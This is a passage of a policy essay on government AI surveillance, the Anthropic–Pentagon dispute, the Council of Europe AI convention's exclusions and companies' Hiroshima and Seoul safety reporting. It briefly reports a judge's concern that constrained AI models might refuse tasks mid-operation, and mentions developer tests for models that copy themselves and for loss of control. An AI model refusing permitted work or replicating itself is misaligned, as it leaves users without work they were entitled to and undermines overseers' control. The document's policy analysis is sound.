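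The Metropolitan Police use a higher threshold and get better results than in this example. Of 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025, the force counted 10 as false, eight of which concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but the laboratory had also found that false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people when the threshold was low, so the threshold affects fairness as well as accuracy.

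Searches of recorded images have a worse record. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of the software that British police used to search their national database. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (almost 10% for Black women). *The Guardian* then reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias but soon reversed the change, because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office says a new algorithm, which it describes as accurate and free of bias, will be available to forces in 2027.

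The best-documented harm is wrongful arrest in the United States after police used facial recognition on recorded images. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred picture of a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. In several cases officers had skipped basic checks, such as whether the suspect had an alibi. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a match alone.

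This evidence weakens the common argument that accuracy justifies the European approach of banning live scanning while allowing searches of old footage. A careful police force can scan live with few errors, and the worst errors have occurred in searches of old footage. The stronger reason for treating live scanning differently is that it affects everyone in the camera's view.

### The argument over police powers

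Supporters of wide police powers point first to arrests. Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Neil Basu, who used to run counter-terrorism policing, makes the same comparison and stresses that an officer makes the final decision. On this view, scanning an innocent person's face and deleting the scan when there is no match does almost no harm compared with failing to catch a rapist. The police also have to look for wanted people somehow, and an officer with a sheet of photographs would be slower and might be no fairer.

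The Home Office adds that during the trial, crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% on the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. These falls are encouraging but weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because the department gives no comparison with similar places without them. The arrests are better evidence of the cameras' effect, although some of those arrested would have been caught anyway.

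Civil liberties groups in Britain call facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Police normally need some reason to check a person's identity, but live scanning lets them check everybody's without one. Greater accuracy doesn't answer this objection and may strengthen it, since a system that never failed could follow anyone across a city.

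Critics also worry that the police will gradually widen the watchlist. There is some evidence of this from the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. The government describes the purpose of its new law as finding wanted people, and this is a different use, although many people will think it reasonable at a crowded street party. Hungary's decision to use the technology on people attending Pride is a more serious example of the same problem.

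Much of the disagreement is about whether a scan that the police delete at once is an intrusion at all. The British judges in the South Wales case accepted that it interferes with privacy but thought the effect on each passer-by negligible. That leaves open whether millions of such effects add up to something serious. The European view is that they do, and that only a grave reason justifies the scans. Requiring a judge's approval before each use would meet part of the British critics' objection without a ban, and there is no evidence in the arrest figures that it would make the cameras useless against serious offenders.

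### Bulk analysis of citizens' data

Governments can learn more about a person from records than from a camera. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, nobody had time to read most of these records. An AI model could combine them into an account of one person's life, and do the same for millions of people.

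This possibility was half of the dispute that led the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum setting out a strategy to accelerate American military dominance in AI (Department of War, 2026). It ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). A supplier that accepted this wording could not forbid any use that the law allowed.

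Anthropic wanted to keep mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons out of its contracts with the Department of War. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the contracts had never included either use. The company accepted lawful foreign intelligence work. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current models too unreliable, but it objected to domestic surveillance on principle. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI, and gave the purchase of Americans' data as an example.

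The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. But analysing data that the government has bought may be lawful and still be what most people would call mass surveillance. Anthropic's exception would prohibit such analysis, which "any lawful use" would allow.

According to Amodei, the Department threatened both to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the restrictions. He called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the designation, and in early March he applied it under two laws. President Trump also told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its suppliers from using Claude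 in their work for the Department.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each law has its own route of appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures that month in a *Preliminary Injunction Order*. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same. The judges wrote in their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. They considered the risk of interfering with military supplies during a conflict more serious than the harm to one company's finances.

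Lin gave a final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that she found the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. Gellis and Masnick's *supply chain risk*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, reported that she held the measures were arbitrary and violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She struck down the designation under one law, Trump's ban, and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

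The judge agreed that the Department could choose its suppliers but rejected the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. The government had argued that the company might keep secret access to its models after delivery, but according to MeriTalk, she found that it had no such access in national security systems. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check" for retaliating against critics.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the Washington court reached the opposite conclusion under the second law, holding by two votes to one that the designation was reasonable and was not retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This concern is different from secret access, since a model's training could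 lead it to refuse a task even if its developer no longer had access to it.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws, but they are hard to reconcile on retaliation. Anthropic is still shut out of Pentagon contracts, though the wider ban is void. On 13 October the company asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

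### Who should set the limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, was the only outsider to file a brief for the Department, against about fifteen for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that judges should review national security claims, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Besides this military argument, there is also a democratic one, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to learn a different set of rules for each product.

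The other side included the American Civil Liberties Union, which made a joint filing with the Center for Democracy & Technology a week after the case began (ACLU, 2026). *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another civil liberties group, treats the company's stand as protected speech. The case for strict limits is that secret surveillance escapes the usual democratic checks, because voters can't object to surveillance they don't know about. While the law lags, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few practical obstacles to such surveillance.

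Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, which Amodei said it was entitled to do, but a weaker reason to declare Anthropic a security risk. The civil liberties argument shows why limits are needed, but not why a company should write them. Limits set by contract last only as long as both sides want the contract, and a rival can accept the terms that Anthropic refused.

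The administration has since ordered agencies to end contracts with any AI company that wishes to limit how the government uses its products. The order came in a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026). Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse the data it buys about Americans. While the memorandum stands, firm limits will have to come from Congress or from a court case about the surveillance itself.

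Other democracies have not settled this either. The AI Act excludes national security, so a European intelligence agency could do the same analysis without breaking the Act. Britain has gone furthest in writing rules for it. Under a 2016 law, its intelligence agencies generally need a warrant, approved by a minister and a judicial commissioner, to keep and examine large sets of personal data, mostly about people of no interest to them. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Britain has stricter rules than the United States on this kind of data, even though it has the most permissive practice on scanning faces.

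## Writing agreements around surveillance and national security

Governments that disagree this much about their own police and intelligence agencies have still signed many AI texts together. Some of these texts leave surveillance out, and others include a clause that excludes it. The governments have dealt with parts of the problem, such as spyware, in separate documents.

### Leaving surveillance out

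The word "surveillance" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or in the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct. At Bletchley, the governments only listed privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention. The G7 went slightly further. Its code includes harm to privacy among the risks that developers should consider, and in the preamble the G7 reminds states of their existing duties under human rights law. That reminder is the closest the G7 came to discussing its members' own conduct. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to add guidelines for governments' use of AI.

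The Paris Call of November 2026 has even less on the subject. The text published by the Dutch government does not mention surveillance, privacy or human rights. The signatories were most worried about misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Governments promised whistleblowers a safe way to raise concerns about "systemic risks", but did not specify whether that would cover an official who reported an intelligence agency's misuse of AI. Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon contracts after refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance, signed the Call despite these omissions.

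There are defensible reasons for the omission. These texts mainly concern the safety of frontier models, and facial recognition doesn't require a frontier model. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and it probably would have refused if the text had included a paragraph against mass surveillance.

The drawback is that a signature is not evidence of how a government treats its own citizens. Bahrain signed the Paris Call alongside Norway and Finland. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, attributed the hacking of at least four Bahraini activists' phones to Bahrain's government. Bahrain could do the same again with better tools without contradicting anything in the Call.

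### The national security clause in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties to the convention must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Under Article 3(2) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

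If a city's police scan faces in a crowded square, the convention applies. The government must have measures to assess and document the risks and to give people a way to complain. If the system significantly affects human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision based on it. The government must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, though it can decide that none is needed. If an intelligence service scans the same square to look for spies, the convention requires none of this.

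The Council of Europe (2024) tried to keep the treaty's national security exclusion narrow in an explanatory report, which helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes unrelated to national security. But the exclusion applies no matter who does the work, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency is also exempt.

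Under the clause, exempted security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. This condition adds little, because those duties already existed and the treaty creates no way to check compliance. Parties must report on how they apply the convention to public bodies and companies, but not on activities they have exempted.

Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, call this a blanket exemption and contrast it with the older European Convention on Human Rights. That treaty lets a government limit privacy or free expression for national security, but only if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. Judges in Strasbourg then decide whether the limit met those conditions. Babická and Giacomin concede that the judges have not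 always been consistent, but the government still has to justify the limit.

The exemption removes more protection in the United States, Canada and Japan than in Europe. The older European Convention on Human Rights still applies to European intelligence agencies, so defenders of the exemption could argue that little is lost. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2023), a civil liberties group, anticipated this argument during the negotiations and pointed out that countries outside Europe would probably join the AI treaty too. Those three countries are not parties to the European convention. They have ratified the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, but no court enforces it.

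### The choice on private companies

A government that joins must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor running cameras for the police. For all other companies, it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare which it has chosen, and can change its choice at any time.

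The treaty doesn't define the other measures. According to the explanatory report, they need not include new legislation, and voluntary measures may be enough. So a government could perhaps meet a binding obligation by citing a code of conduct that its companies are free to ignore. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice because the explanatory report allows so much leeway under either.

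This matters for surveillance because much of it begins with data held by private companies. A broker that uses AI to build profiles of people for its own business is not acting for the state, so the treaty's effect on it would depend on the choice its government made. If an intelligence agency later bought the profiles, its analysis of them would fall under the national security exclusion.

By late October 2026, three signatories had declared how they will apply the treaty to private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the full obligations, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories do not have to declare until they ratify. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, has called on all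 member states to apply the treaty fully to private companies, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported.

### Who wanted the exclusions

It would be easy to blame the United States for both exclusions. The evidence supports this for companies but not for national security.

Stoyanova found that the first drafts, from June 2022 and early 2023, applied to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". They also gave people specific rights, such as having a human review a decision. Both provisions were absent from the July 2023 draft and were never restored. The final treaty sets out what governments must arrange and gives individuals fewer rights that they could claim directly.

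The United States had joined the talks as an observer, along with Canada, Japan, Israel and seven others. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, concludes that the American government and the European Commission dominated the talks. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly to distinguish themselves from China. But Congress had passed no general law on AI, and American negotiators did not want a treaty to regulate companies before Congress did. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility.

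The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies, since its AI Act was about to regulate them. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a long back-and-forth, driven by the need to keep the United States, Canada and Japan on board. The Commission itself suggested an opt-out for private companies to meet American concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. The opt-out would not exempt EU companies from the AI Act, and Germany, France and several other member states valued wide participation over an ambitious text.

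Babická and Giacomin report that the Commission also lobbied for an explicit national security exclusion, covering systems developed exclusively for security and defence, to match the AI Act. The text of an EU decision on the convention, published by EU Monitor, gives a constitutional reason as well. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU had little standing to accept limits on intelligence agencies. Digital Watch reported a proposed exemption for law enforcement too, but the final treaty does not contain one.

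This account depends on leaks and interviews, because the negotiators met in confidence. In 2025 Stoyanova asked the secretariat for governments' positions and learned that they are not public. The committee's chair had earlier called breaches of confidentiality unacceptable and argued that delegates need to be able to take positions without being quoted. Such confidentiality is normal for the Council of Europe, but it means that voters can't find out whether their own government asked for the exemption.

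### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They are the European Union, 15 Council of Europe members and five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed.

No EU member, including France, Germany and Italy, has signed the convention separately. Member states take part through the EU, which ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The AI Act has a national security exclusion in addition to the convention's own, so French and German intelligence agencies are outside the convention on both grounds.

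The treaty was not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU's does not count towards those three. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not do so before April 2027. None of the 20 countries had ratified it by late October. A few small countries could bring it into force without the United States, but its obligations would then fall on governments that build few of the systems in question.

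### Separate texts on narrower problems

The third method is to take one part of the problem and agree on that. The most ambitious example predates the AI summits.

In December 2022 the OECD's 38 members and the European Union adopted a Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities, which covers both policing and national security. They declared that government access to this data should have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, that suppressing dissent is not a legitimate aim, and that more serious intrusions need stricter approval. They also endorsed rules on handling the data, transparency about the legal framework, independent oversight, and redress for people whose rights an agency has violated.

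Trade explains much of this success. In 2020 the EU's top court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Companies on both sides needed the data to keep flowing, and governments needed to show that they could trust one another's agencies.

The declaration is not legally binding, and its principles describe what the members believed their laws already had in common. It deals mainly with data that governments oblige companies to hand over. It sets no specific rule for data that agencies buy, and AI analysis of such data now raises the hardest questions.

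Nobody has renounced the declaration, but American and British actions have tested its principles. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, leaving it with too few members to take formal decisions. Early the same year, newspapers revealed that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. The Home Office then tried to keep even the basic facts of the case secret, but a tribunal refused. The EU's General Court also gave the principles some support in September 2025, when it rejected a challenge to the current data arrangement with the United States.

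The Freedom Online Coalition's March 2023 principles on government use of surveillance technology come closer to AI. They cover internet controls, cameras combined with AI, and the analysis of large datasets. Under them, governments should use these tools lawfully, without discrimination and with proper oversight. The principles fit the face-scanning problem well, but they are voluntary and the coalition has no complaints procedure. Britain could support them while its police scanned millions of faces without a specific law governing the practice.

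The principles have also lost their main sponsor, the United States, which chaired the coalition when it issued them. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to leave the coalition and 65 other international bodies.

Governments have made firmer commitments on commercial spyware, which is software that private companies sell to governments for secretly taking over phones. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens American security or that foreign governments have misused. Three days later, 11 governments, including the United States, promised to set limits on their own use and to stop exports to likely abusers. The group grew to 21 by September 2024. Britain and France began a parallel effort in 2024, the Pall Mall Process, which produced a voluntary code of practice for states the following year.

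Governments have only partly kept these promises. The American immigration agency signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract to check that it complied with the order, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in August 2025. The contract did not necessarily breach the order, which allows spyware that officials judge safe. In Italy, which did not join the 2023 statement, a parliamentary committee confirmed in June 2025 that the intelligence services had used Paragon's software on migrant-rights activists, with legal authorisation.

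### Whether democracies limit only other people's surveillance

Critics often suspect that democracies will condemn surveillance abroad but won't bind their own agencies. The Council of Europe convention gives this suspicion some support. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including through unlawful surveillance, but they exempt their own security services from the convention. The explanatory report attributes such misuse to "some States".

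As a general claim, though, it is too strong. The table shows which texts reach a government's own agencies.

| Text | Its own police | Its own intelligence agencies | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a court |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | In general terms | In general terms | No |
| OECD declaration on government access, 2022 | Yes, for company data | Yes, for company data | No |
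| American spyware order, 2023 | Federal agencies only | Yes | Yes, in one country |
| Freedom Online Coalition principles, 2023 | In general terms | In general terms | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Yes | Not required | Yes, once in force |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No mention | No mention | No |

The OECD declaration is the clearest exception to the pattern of avoiding surveillance and national security, because it covers members' own agencies, including their intelligence work. The UNESCO recommendation is blunter and rules out any use of AI for mass surveillance. But China accepted it too, which suggests that it does little to constrain anyone.

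The European Convention on Human Rights shows that binding limits on surveillance are possible. In 2021 its court ruled that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. The ruling still allowed bulk interception under certain conditions. But governments accepted the court's authority decades before they had AI, and have not agreed to anything as strong since.

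The American spyware order is the most revealing case, because a government restricted its own intelligence agencies without waiting for a treaty. When it did so, officials disclosed that spyware had targeted at least 50 American government personnel abroad, so the tools had become a danger to the government that might have bought them.

A more accurate version of the critics' claim is that democracies will accept principles for their own agencies when the principles match existing law, and will accept binding limits when their own security is at stake. They have not yet agreed on a new, enforceable limit on how intelligence agencies use AI. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026, and suggested mass surveillance as one of the things to prohibit. The Paris Call, published seven weeks before that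 deadline, contains no such prohibition.

### Whether the exclusions were worth it

Campaigners argue that exclusions this wide leave little content in an agreement. Before the final round of talks, a coalition of civil society groups used ECNL's *Open letter CoE AI Convention negotiators do not water down our rights* (2024) to ask negotiators to cover companies fully and reject blanket exemptions for national security. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that the convention's principles were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they might be hard to enforce. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, objected that both the convention and the AI Act would let governments hide anything done in the name of national security.

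The exemption is open to abuse because the treaty does not define national security. A government that wants to watch protesters can call them a security threat, and the exemption applies without anyone outside the country having to agree. Governments are most likely to use this label for the people most likely to suffer from surveillance.

The usual reply is that there would be no treaty without the exclusions. Hoxtell partly agrees, finding that the compromises weakened the convention but made it easier for more countries to join. The convention still covers ordinary policing, border control, welfare decisions and the courts, which affect far more people than espionage does.

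The reply is more convincing for the national security exclusion than for the concession on companies. The EU, the only party to have ratified, could hardly have joined a treaty that governed its members' intelligence agencies, so without some national security clause the convention might have no ratifications. Negotiators made the concession on companies mainly to bring in the United States and its allies. The United States has signed, but neither it nor those allies have ratified, and the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, seems unlikely to.

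Even the national security clause could have been narrower. The negotiators could have kept security activities inside the treaty and let governments restrict its obligations when doing so was lawful, necessary and proportionate. European governments already accept that test from the European Court of Human Rights, and all the OECD's members, including the United States, endorsed similar ideas in 2022 for government access to data held by companies. Governments probably objected less to the standard than to making it binding in a new AI treaty.

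## Getting companies to report what they do

Governments first applied their shared principles to AI developers through two main voluntary arrangements. The G7 had the OECD write a questionnaire on the Hiroshima code of conduct, and organisations fill it in and publish their answers. At the Seoul summit, companies that build frontier models agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under both, companies describe their own conduct, and outsiders have few ways to check what they say.

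### How the Hiroshima questionnaire works

For more than a year after the G7 published its code in October 2023, the public had no organised way to find out which companies followed it. During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code, and the OECD opened a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had already promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese firms.

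An organisation may report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments), or has endorsed the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot take part.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study of the early reports (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The sections covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it pays for, and what it does for the public good. Most questions were open, with no limit on the length of the answer. One asked how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development, and another asked whether it has a programme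 for detecting insider threats.

The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that it comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, and the OECD then publishes the answers in full. Staff do not "assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A place on the list is therefore not an endorsement or a certification that the organisation follows the code.

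The OECD can remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, or that turns out to have acted inconsistently with its report. Removal on the second ground could be a serious sanction, but the OECD does not investigate, so it would have to wait for a journalist, regulator or whistleblower to discover the inconsistency.

It is not obvious who the reports are for. In feedback described in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the companies named several audiences, including regulators, business customers, the general public and their own staff. Some saw a report as a diplomatic gesture and others as preparation for future regulation. Many said that preparing it had been useful internally. Bogen and colleagues also found that writing a report can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. Reporting can therefore have a modest effect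 on what companies do. The framework is less well known outside the companies. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the field, and about half knew of it but not in any detail.

### From 19 organisations to 31

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total under the first version eventually reached 25. On 28 May 2026 it launched version 2.0 in Paris. The new form keeps the same seven sections but combines multiple-choice questions with written answers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Organisations now answer according to their role, as model developers, application developers or deployers of other people's systems. The OECD (2026) says it also updated the form for AI agents and simplified it for small companies.

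On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under the new version, and four more followed in November. The increase from 19 to 31 makes participation look stronger than it is. According to the OECD's list, about 16 of the 31 had reported before. Nine participants in the first version, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported under the second by the end of November. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new form, but only about 20 of them had done so.

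Most of the newcomers are also not developers of the most advanced systems, for whom the G7 wrote its code. Nine of the 31 are French, whereas no French organisation used the first version. The nine include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched version 2.0, which probably explains much of the French interest. A Korean preparatory school, which is also outside the group the code was written for, has reported both times.

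The frontier developers that reported in October are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and, it appears, Google. Meta, xAI and Apple have never reported. In May 2026 Mistral AI pledged to report, but it had not done so by the end of November. A customer comparing the main American models could therefore read reports from several developers, but not from Meta, which makes Llama, or xAI, which makes Grok.

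### What the answers contain

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would help readers judge whether these worked. Most also did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on its models, so even two careful reports might not be comparable.

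The OECD's own analysis (2025) was more positive. It found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. But it was analysing the companies' own accounts, and a large firm has more staff to write a good one. Bogen and colleagues, however, noticed that some developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, gave less detail even though they were under the most public scrutiny and could have given the most. These developers sometimes referred readers to documents they had already published.

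The companies' answers differ clearly on the question about testing before a model leaves development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, tried to break GPT-4o before its launch. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's internal teams and lists the dangers it tests for, including cyberattacks and models that spread copies of themselves. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which directs readers to a page on the company's website. None of the three answers specifies a test result that would stop a release.

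Version 2.0 should make reports easier to compare because readers can line up developers' multiple-choice answers. It does not address verification, and ticked boxes may tell readers less than written paragraphs would. Microsoft belonged to the informal task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia. Consulting the companies that will fill in the form makes sense, but they have little reason to ask for awkward questions. Bogen and colleagues expect some companies to resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices, and note that companies interviewed by researchers at the University of Tokyo objected to a proposal to score the reports.

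### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 ask for less paperwork and a more difficult decision. The 16 original companies included most of the large American developers as well as Mistral, the Korean firms Naver and Samsung, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Each promised to do the following:

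1. assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before releasing them;
2. set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
3. explain how it would keep the risks below the thresholds;
4. refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so;
5. publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit of February 2025.

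The companies agreed to publish a document by a deadline, so these commitments are easier to check than most of what governments have promised each other. They also agreed to set the kind of threshold that ministers at the same summit put off. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them later.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, though xAI's framework was a draft. The six original signatories missing from METR's count included Mistral, Samsung and IBM. Hardly any developer had such a document before 2023, so the commitments probably had some effect. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit.

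Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, graded the quality of the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Their main criticism was that the commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their risk management. It may be fairer to compare the companies with the best practice among their peers. A developer that copied that practice on every point would score 54%.

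By July 2026 the frameworks had become fuller. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating them as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides. The timing suggests that the approaching laws caused at least some of the improvement, so it is weak evidence for what voluntary promises achieve alone. The Hiroshima reports contain a similar hint. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) highlighted the companies' emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

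The most important change went in the other direction. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers adopt them too. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back" and wants the company to reverse it.

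Anthropic has a point, since less careful rivals can undercut a developer that pauses alone, just as one country can undercut another. But the same reasoning badly weakens the Seoul commitments, because each company promised to stop regardless of what the others did. If the developer with the highest-rated framework won't promise to stop alone, the others can't be expected to.

### One answer and the framework behind it

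Many of the answers frontier developers gave to the Hiroshima questionnaire summarize their safety frameworks. Comparing Microsoft's answers with its framework shows how much a reader learns from the questionnaire.

The first question is how an organisation defines and classifies risks. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (15 April 2025) names three capabilities that the company tracks in its most capable models: significantly helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, significantly helping someone plan a highly disruptive cyberattack, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may deploy a low- or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model first needs further review and stronger protections. If the company cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it "will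 pause development and deployment" until it can.

This is one of the better answers because it commits Microsoft to a definite action. But it leaves out the line between medium and high risk, so readers can't tell from it when the further review or the pause should begin. They have to look in the February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has an appendix of thresholds for each capability. That version covers five areas instead of three, having added loss of control and harmful manipulation.

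The OECD did not publish Microsoft's next Hiroshima report until 2 October, so for about eight months anyone relying on the company's latest report would have missed two of the five areas. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also went almost 18 months between published reports. The OECD was revising the questionnaire for part of that time, which is a reasonable excuse, but developers release new models far more often than every 18 months.

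In its answer, Microsoft says external experts help evaluate the tracked capabilities "as appropriate", the same qualifier the Hiroshima code uses for outside testing. Neither document is evidence of how Microsoft treated any particular model.

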